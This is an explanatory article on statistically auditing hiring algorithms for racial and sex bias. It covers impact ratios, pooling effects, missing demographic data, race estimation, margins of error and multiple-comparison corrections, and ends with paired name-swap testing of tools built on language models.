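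New York allows employers to share an audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that when employers did so, a reader often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. They also found identical figures in audits posted by different companies. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same underlying analyses, so a reader might mistake them for four separate pieces of evidence.

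Vendors' own tests can be just as hard to interpret. ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026) reports an internal test of a tool that rates how well a CV matches a job description. The test pooled more than 48,000 CVs, and the lowest impact ratio was 0.97 by sex and 0.98 by race. ADP does not state which employers or jobs the CVs came from, when people submitted them, or which of the tool's four ratings counted as selection. It promises independent testing after the pilot and warns that the results do not guarantee that the tool will be free of bias at any particular client.

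Pooling data from different jobs can hide disparities, because a disparity in one job can cancel out a disparity in another. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), in which one tool screens applicants for warehouse and finance jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
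|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 400 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 (White) |
| Finance | 240 of 400 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 400 of 800 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in each job but gets a perfect score when the two jobs are combined. Its higher selection rate for Black applicants at the warehouse does not help a Black applicant for the finance job.

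Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool recommends 60 per cent of all warehouse applicants and 30 per cent of all finance applicants, whatever their race. If 600 of 800 White applicants apply to the warehouse and 600 of 800 Black applicants apply to finance, the pooled selection rates are 52.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.71. An auditor who looked only at the pooled rates would report adverse impact, although the tool recommended both groups at the same rate in each job.

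### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues measured how much pooling data hid at a real vendor, pymetrics, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

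Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58 per cent of applicants. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, because a position drew about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all.

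With all positions pooled, the tool recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were also above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, meaning unlikely to result from chance alone.

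When a researcher tests hundreds of positions, some will look significant by chance. The study's main results therefore include a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of flagged positions. The table gives the results with and without the correction.

| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Group's applications that went to those positions (corrected) |
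|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

The correction removes nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants, but most of those for Black and Asian applicants remain. The uncorrected figures may still matter in law, because a regulator can investigate a single position without testing hundreds of others. The affected positions attracted a large share of Black applicants' applications, which is why about a tenth of positions account for a quarter of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced.

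Applications are easily confused with applicants. In the paper, 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications were to an affected position, and 30.7 per cent of Black applicants applied to one. Stanford HAI's article, which the researchers wrote for general readers, gives 26 per cent as the share of applicants.

Less drastic pooling, by broad occupation such as sales or management, also hid the problem. Every average impact ratio for Black and Asian applicants was above 0.8, except in architecture and engineering. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position, and point out that New York's worked example of a vendor audit seems to pool everything.

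The records also let the researchers follow individuals from one employer to another. Of people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation. That is only about 20 people, but for every number of applications the researchers examined, repeated rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. Other researchers had earlier sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found repeated rejections about as often as independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics pattern might partly reflect weaker candidates, since the data contain no separate measure of ability. Whatever its cause, an employer's bias test would miss the pattern, because each employer sees only its own rejections.

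#### The earlier audit of seven models

Pymetrics had already passed an outside audit. In the summer of 2020, Wilson and colleagues examined the code behind seven completed models. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors confirmed that the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and did not feed race or sex into the models. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data.

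The two studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics' pre-launch test, which used the balanced bias group. Their agreement with the company excluded both combinations of race and sex and the yearly retests of live models. They noted that the bias group might not represent real applicants, and relied on the company's statement that it retested live models and replaced any that failed. Bommasani and colleagues measured outcomes for real applicants. Their results give some reason to doubt that the retests caught every problem, though a position could show adverse impact over four years even if pymetrics replaced its model partway through.

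#### Limits of the data

Only 40 per cent of applicants in the pymetrics records had stated their race. Many positions therefore had too few applicants of known race to test, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who do not.

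The data come from one vendor, pymetrics, and end in 2022, and results for its games may not carry over to tools that read CVs. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers instead of the single cut-off of 0.5. Applicants came from around the world, with London the most common city, so US racial categories and the four-fifths rule fit some of them poorly. The researchers don't know whom the employers finally hired, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with less adverse impact, which matters in US discrimination cases.

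The comparison between pooled and separate results still holds, since both use the same records. An employer with enough applicants should report each job's results separately and include the pooled figure only as a supplement.

### People whose group is unknown

A tester normally learns a person's race or sex by asking. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), on measuring disparities with imperfect group data, describes people's own answers as the gold standard. This information is often missing because employers don't ask or people don't answer. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the New York audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

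They calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected k, and another x applicants are of unknown group. If all x belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

k / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

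In a hypothetical case, a tool selected 500 of the 1,000 applicants known to be in group A and 45 of the 100 known to be in group B, so group B's published impact ratio is 0.90. Another 22 applicants did not state their group. If they all belong to group B, its selection rate is between 45/122 and 67/122, or 37 and 55 per cent, depending on how many of them were selected. The impact ratio could then be from 0.74 to 1.10, so missing group data for 2 per cent of applicants makes it unclear whether the tool passes the four-fifths test.

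Gerchick and colleagues found that, among audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of the published impact ratios could fall below 0.8 in this extreme case. The share dropped to 28 per cent under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the invented case, this assumption would put 2 of the 22 in group B, and the group's ratio would be between 0.88 and 0.92.

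The 70 per cent figure assumes that everyone with missing demographic data belongs to the group being examined and that the tool rejected them all, so it should not be read as an estimate of how many tools break the rule. But the milder assumption is probably too favourable to the tools, since groups may differ in how willing they are to answer. The researchers' review of the literature suggested that people with missing data rarely resemble those whose data is known.

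An auditor can narrow the range because it knows whether the tool selected each applicant whose group is unknown. If the tool selected 11 of the 22, the worst case for group B is that all 11 rejected applicants belong to it. The group's selection rate is then 45/111, or 41 per cent, and its impact ratio is 0.81, just above the threshold. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing selection rates for people who did not state their group, which New York does not require.

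### Estimating race from names and addresses

Some testers fill the gap by estimating each person's race. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on who lives in each area. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes its two ingredients, the probability of a surname given a person's race and the probability of a race given the person's area. Bayes' theorem combines them:

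P(race | surname, area) = P(surname | race) × P(race | area) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 4,000 White people have a certain surname. In an area that is 20 per cent Black and 80 per cent White, equal numbers of Black and White people are expected to have the surname, so someone with it has a 50 per cent probability of being Black. In an area that is 60 per cent Black and 40 per cent White, the probability is 86 per cent. A later version of the method adds first names, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

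The formula assumes that each surname is equally common among people of the same race wherever they live. This is doubtful for a category like "Asian", which in the census covers people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese origin, who have different surnames and may live in different places. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, reduce the problem by using voter registration lists to find out how common each surname is in each area. In addition, the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files leave out many minority surnames because few people have them. *Observing Context* warns that the resulting errors are strongly correlated with race, so they do not average out in a large sample.

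Even accurate race probabilities can give the wrong fairness gap. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 50 per cent probability of being Black and a 50 per cent probability of being White, and half are in fact Black. The tool recommends 20 of the 50 Black applicants and 30 of the 50 White applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. A tester who counts every applicant as half Black and half White will find 25 recommendations out of 50 in each group, and therefore no gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the standard estimate is biased unless race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, area and other recorded characteristics. This is a serious weakness, because the main purpose of a bias test is to find out whether race makes a difference.

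Assigning each person to the most likely group may bias estimates. *ℓBISG* (2026) notes that using the probabilities instead, with suitable methods, can give unbiased estimates in such cases. It also says that BISG is rare outside the United States because few countries have a table of surnames by race. The paper's own method can work from lists of names associated with a group.

New York does not allow estimated race or sex in its audits. HackerRank's 2024 report on a tool that flags suspected plagiarism in coding tests nevertheless used software that guessed both from applicants' names. The auditor, BABL AI, classed the result as "test data", warned readers about its limits and passed it. The software could not assign a race to 1,053 applicants. The published tables list 1,070 Black applicants in total but 807 Black men and 807 Black women, which cannot all be correct.

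A company that has no survey data yet can reasonably use estimates of group membership in an internal check, to decide whether to look more closely. These estimates are weak evidence that a tool is fair, because their errors can hide a gap between groups.

### The privacy objection

Many organisations would rather not collect group data such as applicants' race. A leak could expose the applicants, and a recruiter who saw the data could use it to discriminate. Applicants may also doubt that the employer wants the information for their benefit. Contracts can also affect how a company gets group data. HackerRank guessed race from names with its own copy of free software so that it didn't have to send the names to another company, and gave its data-protection contract with customers as the reason.

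A company can collect demographic data without giving recruiters or the model access to them. This is a better reply to the fear of misuse than the standard one, which Gerchick and colleagues quote from earlier research, that "organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see". The standard reply is true but doesn't address misuse. Pymetrics asked its demographic questions after the games and made them optional. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the answers were absent from the training data, and worked with records from which the company had removed names and other identifying details.

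Leaving race out of the records also does not prevent unequal treatment. The pymetrics models never used race, and many still had adverse impact. Estimating race is not clearly more respectful of privacy than asking about it in a survey, because an applicant can leave a question blank but can't stop a company from guessing her race from her surname and address.

The response rate depends partly on the employer. Pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues that over 75 per cent of players completed its survey, but only 40 per cent of applicants in the later records had stated their race, probably in part because each client could decide whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues worry that findings like theirs will make vendors less willing to collect or share such data. A company that never asks can truthfully state that it has found no disparity, so a rule that requires testing probably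 also needs to require companies to ask.

### Groups too small to report

Gerchick and colleagues found that New York's 2 per cent rule for small groups often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the impact ratios. When these groups did appear, they were usually so small that a handful of people with missing information could have moved their ratios to almost any value.

A minimum number of people is a better guide than a minimum percentage to whether a group is large enough for a useful selection rate. In ADP's test, 2 per cent was more than 970 people, which is easily enough. In a test of 500 applicants, 2 per cent would be 10 people, and one decision would change the group's selection rate by 10 percentage points. Following federal guidance, Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race.

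Tables can also leave people out without explanation. ADP knew the sex of 48,061 people in its test, but the four racial groups in its results add up to 47,583. The other 478 are in none of these groups, although ADP lists zero people of unknown race. They may belong to smaller groups that the company left out. ADP could have accounted for them by adding a line with their number and selection rate.

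Large categories, by contrast, can hide differences between the groups within them. If a tool favours applicants of Indian origin and disfavours those of Vietnamese origin, the result for "Asian" applicants can look normal, just as the results for the warehouse and finance jobs cancelled out. Dividing the data further can reveal this. In the pymetrics data, 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 26 per cent for Black applicants as a whole. Part of that increase may arise because each group is compared with the group selected at the highest rate, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more and smaller groups.

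An employer with few applicants from a group can combine several years of data for that group and its comparator, and use only the latest year for larger groups. The combined figure will be slower to show a recent change, so the employer should show the years covered next to it.

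## Calculating the result and its margin of error

Suppose an employer's hiring software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.80, so the software just passes the four-fifths rule. If it had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the software would have failed.

If these 200 people are everyone who applied, the figures describe the past exactly. But most readers want to know how the software will treat the next applicants, and the rates would have been slightly different with another 200 people. A significance test and a margin of error both measure how much of a result could be due to who happened to apply.

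### One calculation from start to finish

The significance test starts by assuming that the software selects men and women at the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate pools everyone:

pooled rate = (50 + 40) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

standard error = √[0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 0.070

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.070 = 1.42

The standard error is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. The observed gap is 1.42 times that size, so z is 1.42. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens 5 per cent of the time when the underlying rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the rates are equal. Here it is 0.16, so the result is not significant. Bommasani and colleagues used the same test on the pymetrics positions. The test is unreliable when only a handful of people were selected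 or rejected, and Fisher's exact test is then a better choice.

The margin of error is more informative. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − 0.40)/40 + (1 − 0.50)/50] = 0.158

95% interval = 0.80 × e^(±1.96 × 0.158) = 0.59 to 1.09

If the employer repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true ratio. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the interval would be much narrower.

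| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.49 | 0.73 to 0.88 |

The two tests give the same ratio but support different conclusions. The smaller test is compatible with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. The larger test leaves almost no doubt that the software selects women at a lower rate, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

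Even a low ratio with a narrow interval would not be enough to condemn the software, because the employer could still defend it as a business necessity. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives the example of Duke Power Co., which lost in the US Supreme Court because its diploma requirement kept a disproportionate number of Black employees from promotion and had little to do with how well people did the job. A bias test can establish that a requirement has a disproportionate effect, but not whether it is related to job performance.

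The interval also accounts only for chance variation in who applied. It does not account for error from applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and it will be too narrow if the same people appear in the data several times.

### How many people a test needs

An employer might want to know whether its true ratio is comfortably above the threshold, say 0.90, or right at 0.80. Suppose the true ratio is 0.90 and the employer wants an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval will lie above 0.80. If a and b are the two groups' selection rates, the number of people needed in each group is:

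n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 − a)/a + (1 − b)/b] / [ln(0.90/0.80)]²

The value 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With selection rates of 50 and 45 per cent, n is about 1,260. The table gives n for other cases.

| True impact ratio | People per group, if the top group's rate is 50% | People per group, if the top group's rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 320 | 2,840 |
| 0.90 | 1,260 | 10,800 |
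| 0.85 | 5,020 | 42,200 |

Selective employers need far more applicants because the ratio depends on the few people they select. The size of the smaller group also limits the test. With selection rates of 50 and 45 per cent, an employer with an unlimited number of men would still need about 690 women.

Many groups in real audits are much smaller than this. If 30 men and 30 women apply and the software selects 15 of the men, the gap is statistically significant only if the software selects seven or fewer of the women, a ratio of 0.47 or less. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, warns that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no disparity or that the smallest group is too small to reveal one. A tester should therefore calculate the required group sizes before running the test, and should not treat a non-significant result from a small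 group as evidence of fairness.

### Practical and statistical significance

A gap is practically significant if it is large enough to matter and statistically significant if chance could not easily have produced it, and it can be either one without the other.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.57 | 0.57 to 1.07 |
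| 500 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | 0.86 | 3.14 | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The four-fifths rule flags only the first of these results, the one that chance could most easily explain. A significance test flags only the other two, including a gap of 2 percentage points that few people would consider serious. The pymetrics study flagged a result only when both tests did, so it would have flagged none of the three.

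The main criticism of the four-fifths rule is that it ignores sample size. If software selects men and women at the same underlying rate of 50 per cent, and 100 of each apply, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will still fall below 0.8 in about one test in nine. With 30 of each, this happens in more than a third of tests. The rule also has a sharp threshold, so the outcome for one applicant can turn a pass into a fail.

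Another criticism, made in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), is that people mistake the rule for the law itself. Under the federal regulation, which the paper reprints, enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may also count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The second result in the table, with a ratio of 0.86, might qualify, so an employer can't rely on being above 0.8.

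The four-fifths rule is easy to calculate and explain, and it addresses a weakness of significance tests. With enough applicants, almost any difference becomes significant, so an employer that relied on significance alone would be more likely to fail the test as it grew, even if its treatment of applicants did not change. Requiring a minimum gap prevents this. The exact figure of four-fifths is harder to defend, and the federal guidelines that contain it may soon disappear, but a tester needs some such threshold. It is sensible to use the ratio to judge the size of a gap and the confidence interval to judge how strongly the data support it.

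### Testing many groups or positions at once

Each comparison at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no real disparity, so 100 such comparisons will produce about five false alarms. The chance of at least one false alarm in m independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 40 per cent for ten comparisons and 64 per cent for twenty. If an audit covers two sexes, five racial groups and their ten combinations, and compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate in its set, it makes 14 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51 per cent.

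In the pymetrics study, chance alone would produce significant results for about 37 positions for Hispanic applicants, close to the 46 the study flagged before correction. For Black applicants, chance would account for about 39 of the 136 positions flagged. These estimates are rough because the study did not rely on significance alone and compared each group with the most selected one, but they help explain why so few of the findings for Hispanic applicants remained after correction.

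The study used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank k with a limit of k/m × 0.05. The tester then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit, and flags that result and every result ranked before it. The table gives an invented example with ten positions.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant without correction | Significant after correction |
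|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 to 10 | 0.12 or more | 0.025 to 0.050 | No | No |

The third and fourth positions may have real disparities that the corrected test missed. Suppose only one of the ten positions has a real disparity, with selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent and 400 applicants in each group. A single uncorrected test would detect it about 81 per cent of the time. If no other position has a low p-value, the correction requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, and the chance of detection falls to about 51 per cent. Of the 48 computing and mathematical positions tested in the pymetrics data, 15 showed adverse impact on Black applicants before correction and 8 did after it.

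Correction also lets a vendor hide problems. By adding a few hundred positions where nobody expects a disparity, the vendor makes the limits stricter for the positions that matter. The tester should therefore decide which comparisons to group before seeing the results. The tester should also publish both the corrected and uncorrected findings, because an applicant for one job has good reason to care about the uncorrected result for that job.

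Testers can also report fewer trivial findings by testing each gap against a tolerance instead of zero. In an example in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, the auditor flags a group only if the data show that its rate of favourable decisions differs from the target by more than 0.05, or 5 percentage points. In the test with 1,000 men and 1,000 women and rates of 50 and 40 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the gap is 5.7 to 14.3 points. The whole interval is above 5 points, so a tester using that tolerance would flag the gap. The tester would not flag the same gap in the smaller test, because its interval runs from about −4 to 24 points, which includes gaps below 5 points.

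### Why small samples overstate gaps

Even a test with no false alarms can report gaps that are too large. Suppose software assesses two people from each of two groups and gives each person a random 50 per cent chance of selection, so the true gap is zero. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, six give no gap, eight give a gap of 50 percentage points and two give a gap of 100 points. If the tester records only the size of the gap, the average is 37.5 points, because positive and negative gaps cancel out only when the tester also records which group was ahead.

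The effect shrinks as the groups grow, but it is still noticeable at realistic group sizes. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) calculates it exactly for two groups that both have a true rate of 50 per cent.

| People in the smaller group | People in the larger group | Average measured gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 400 | 4.5 points |
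| 500 | 2,000 | 2.0 points |

The overstatement is much smaller when the true gap is large relative to the noise. With groups of 500 and 2,000 people and a true gap of 5 points, it is 0.04 points. Small gaps in small groups are therefore the most prone to exaggeration.

Comparing more groups makes chance differences look larger, because the tester picks out the highest and lowest rates. If five groups of 100 people all have a true selection rate of 50 per cent, the lowest impact ratio will average about 0.79, and roughly half of tests will put at least one group below 0.8. A system can therefore look less fair by race than by sex simply because there are more racial groups.

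Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of how much a model's performance varies across groups, including the difference between the best and worst group and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups, and every summary overstated the true variation. For the variance, they derived the exact amount:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the groups' rates

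A tester can correct the measured variance by subtracting an estimate of the formula's last term. In one simulation, a model was 80 per cent accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance between groups was therefore zero, but the formula gives an expected measured variance of 0.0032, a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points.

Many testers would calculate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. In this simulation, none of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals for the measured variance contained the true value. Subtracting the error term once did not help, because the redrawn samples contain two layers of random noise, one from the original data and one from the redrawing. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both layers, 99.7 per cent of the intervals contained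 the true value.

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes from US census records. The smallest of the eight age groups made up 0.1 per cent of the test data. Without correction, the model's true-positive rates appeared to vary significantly by race and by age. After correction, the intervals for that variation included zero, so the data were too thin to establish a difference, though one may still exist.

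When comparing two groups, a tester can avoid most of the problem by reporting the gap with its sign and an interval. The correction is more useful for summarising dozens of groups in one number.

### Whether the same verdict would come up again

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, measured how far results vary with the sample. For each of eight datasets, they trained a single model, left it unchanged, and recalculated its fairness measures on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people. The results varied widely on some datasets, including one of applications for home-equity loans. Sampling theory would predict much of this variation. With 500 people in each group and selection rates near 50 per cent, the measured gap in selection rates falls within about 6 percentage points of the true gap in 95 per cent of samples, so a true gap of 5 points could appear as anything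 from −1 to 11.

Their remedy is to calculate the largest gap that could arise if the people in the sample had been slightly different. They measure "slightly" with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the records would have to move to turn one dataset into another. In the simplest version, each person's data may shift by a small fixed amount, and only people close to the cut-off can then change outcome:

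largest gap ≤ measured gap + (share of people close to the cut-off / smaller group's share of the data)

The largest possible gap is 8 points if the measured gap is 3 points, 1 per cent of people are close to the cut-off, and the smaller group makes up 20 per cent of the data. The method accounts for more than sampling error, but it requires someone to decide how large a shift is plausible, and it assumes that the recorded groups and outcomes are correct.

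In *VFR-Audit*, Joy, Vo and Chua (2026) studied whether a repeated audit gives the same verdict, using models that predict how long patients will stay in hospital. According to Ceross and Zhu, the three researchers redrew the data within groups, changed the size of the audit and evaluated the data by hospital. Redrawing is simple enough for most testers to try. If software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90, but about a fifth of redrawn samples would give a ratio below 0.8. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women at the same rates, fewer than 1 per cent would.

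A verdict that recurs across resamples can still be wrong, because resampling repeats any flaw in how the employer collected the data. The verdict can also depend on how the tester constructs the interval. Ceross and Zhu compared updated models with their original versions and found that two bootstrap methods sometimes gave different verdicts on the same data. The tester should therefore choose the method in advance.

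Differences in computer arithmetic can change a borderline verdict. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models on the same records while changing how the hardware and software did the arithmetic. Faster, less precise settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts where the interval contained the tolerance, and none of the other 43. The researchers made that comparison after seeing the results, but they found the same pattern when they tested a larger language model under a rule fixed in advance. For that model, 2 of the 5 verdicts where the interval contained the tolerance changed, and none of the other 15 did. No four-fifths verdict changed. In one case, a slight change in the arithmetic moved a gap from 0.04999 to 0.0501, across a tolerance of 0.05. These results are good evidence for treating a result as unsettled whenever its interval contains the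 tolerance.

### What to report

A tester who set a tolerance beforehand can give one of three verdicts. The system passes if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval is on the other side. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The entry below uses the earlier example with a ratio of 0.86.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 500 of 1,000 men and 430 of 1,000 women selected |
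| Selection rates | 50% and 43% |
| Impact ratio | 0.86 |
| 95% interval and method | 0.78 to 0.95, logarithm of the ratio |
| Number of comparisons | 1, so no correction |
| Tolerance, fixed before the test | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Verdict | Inconclusive |

The counts are the most important item, because a reader can use them to recalculate everything else except the number of comparisons and the tolerance. Ceross and Zhu recommend that the tester also explain how the organisation obtained the data and why it chose that tolerance. They suggest basing the tolerance on how well the system works overall, how much its errors harm each group, and the views of experts and the people affected.

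The software in this example would pass a strict four-fifths rule but fail a significance test against zero difference. Calling the result "inconclusive" is less satisfying, and an employer may be tempted to present it as a pass, but it gives the employer a definite next step, which is to retest when more people have applied. If the selection rates stayed the same, the interval would lie entirely above 0.80 once about 1,710 men and 1,710 women had applied.

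## Testing systems built on language models

Suppose the employer replaces its scoring software with a tool built on a language model, a program that generates text. The tool's vendor usually rents the model from a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For each applicant, the tool sends the model instructions, the job description and the CV, and turns the reply into a recommendation. The tester has to test this whole arrangement, because a change to any part can change who gets an interview.

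If the tool makes decisions, the employer can still calculate an impact ratio from them. Some tools only give recruiters a written assessment, which the tester has to turn into numbers. One way is to count words. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found more adjectives suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting agency in language models' recommendations of women than in those of men. Much of that difference came from the CVs, in which the researchers had described women with words like "empathetic" and men with words like "decisive". Another way is to have a second language model grade the text, but the grader can make mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that two grading models each reached the same conclusion as human judges in 22 of 23 comparisons, and both got the same one wrong. People should therefore check a sample of the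 grades, even when two graders agree.

The same CV can also get different replies on different runs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. If "yes" has a probability of 52 per cent and "no" 48 per cent, the model answers "yes" in about 52 runs out of 100 at temperature 1, and should always answer "yes", the likelier word, at temperature 0. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities shift slightly between identical requests, because suppliers process each request in a batch with other customers' requests and use different chips. A borderline applicant could therefore get different answers on different runs even at temperature 0.

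Temperature also affects how large a bias looks. If changing the name lowered the probability of "yes" from 52 to 49 per cent, about 3 decisions in 100 would change at temperature 1, and nearly all of them would change at temperature 0. The test should use the same temperature as the live tool.

### The paired test, step by step

A tester can send a language model the same CV twice and change only the name. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by answering job advertisements with fictitious applications.

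1. Collect CVs like those the employer receives, including borderline ones. If the tool rejects a CV under any name, its yes-or-no decisions on that CV cannot reveal a gap.
2. Make two copies of each CV that differ only in the name, or in another signal of group membership such as a pronoun. Use many names for each group, because a name can also suggest age, class or nationality.
3. Send every copy through the complete tool several times, in random order, with the instructions and settings that real applicants face.
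4. Average the runs for each copy and subtract one average from the other.
5. Average these differences across all the CVs, and calculate the interval from how much they vary between CVs.

In this invented example, the tool scores eight CVs from 0 to 100, and each score is the average of five runs.

| CV | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
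| 2 | 64 | 63 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 71 | −1 |
| 4 | 58 | 54 | 4 |
| 5 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 6 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| 7 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 8 | 88 | 86 | 2 |

mean difference = 16 / 8 = 2.0 points

standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √8 = 2.0 / √8 = 0.71

95% interval = 2.0 ± 2.36 × 0.71 = 0.3 to 3.7 points

The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because the sample is small. A tester who treated the two columns as separate groups instead of pairs would get an interval of about −11 to 15 points, because the CVs differ from one another much more than two copies of the same CV do.

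It would also be a mistake to treat the 40 runs in each column as 40 applicants. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each score, but they provide no information about other CVs. If D is the standard deviation of the true difference between CVs, R is the standard deviation between runs of the same copy, r is the number of runs per copy and n is the number of CVs, then:

standard error = √[(D² + 2R²/r) / n]

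Suppose D is 3 points, R is 4 points and the tester can make 1,000 requests. The standard error of the average gap is 0.39 points with 100 CVs and five runs per copy, and 0.29 points with 500 CVs and one run per copy. Using more CVs therefore gives a more precise estimate than repeating runs, but the tester needs some repeats to find out how often one applicant would get conflicting answers.

For yes-or-no decisions, only pairs in which the two copies get different answers contribute to the gap. If b pairs favour one group, c pairs favour the other and n is now the total number of pairs:

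gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

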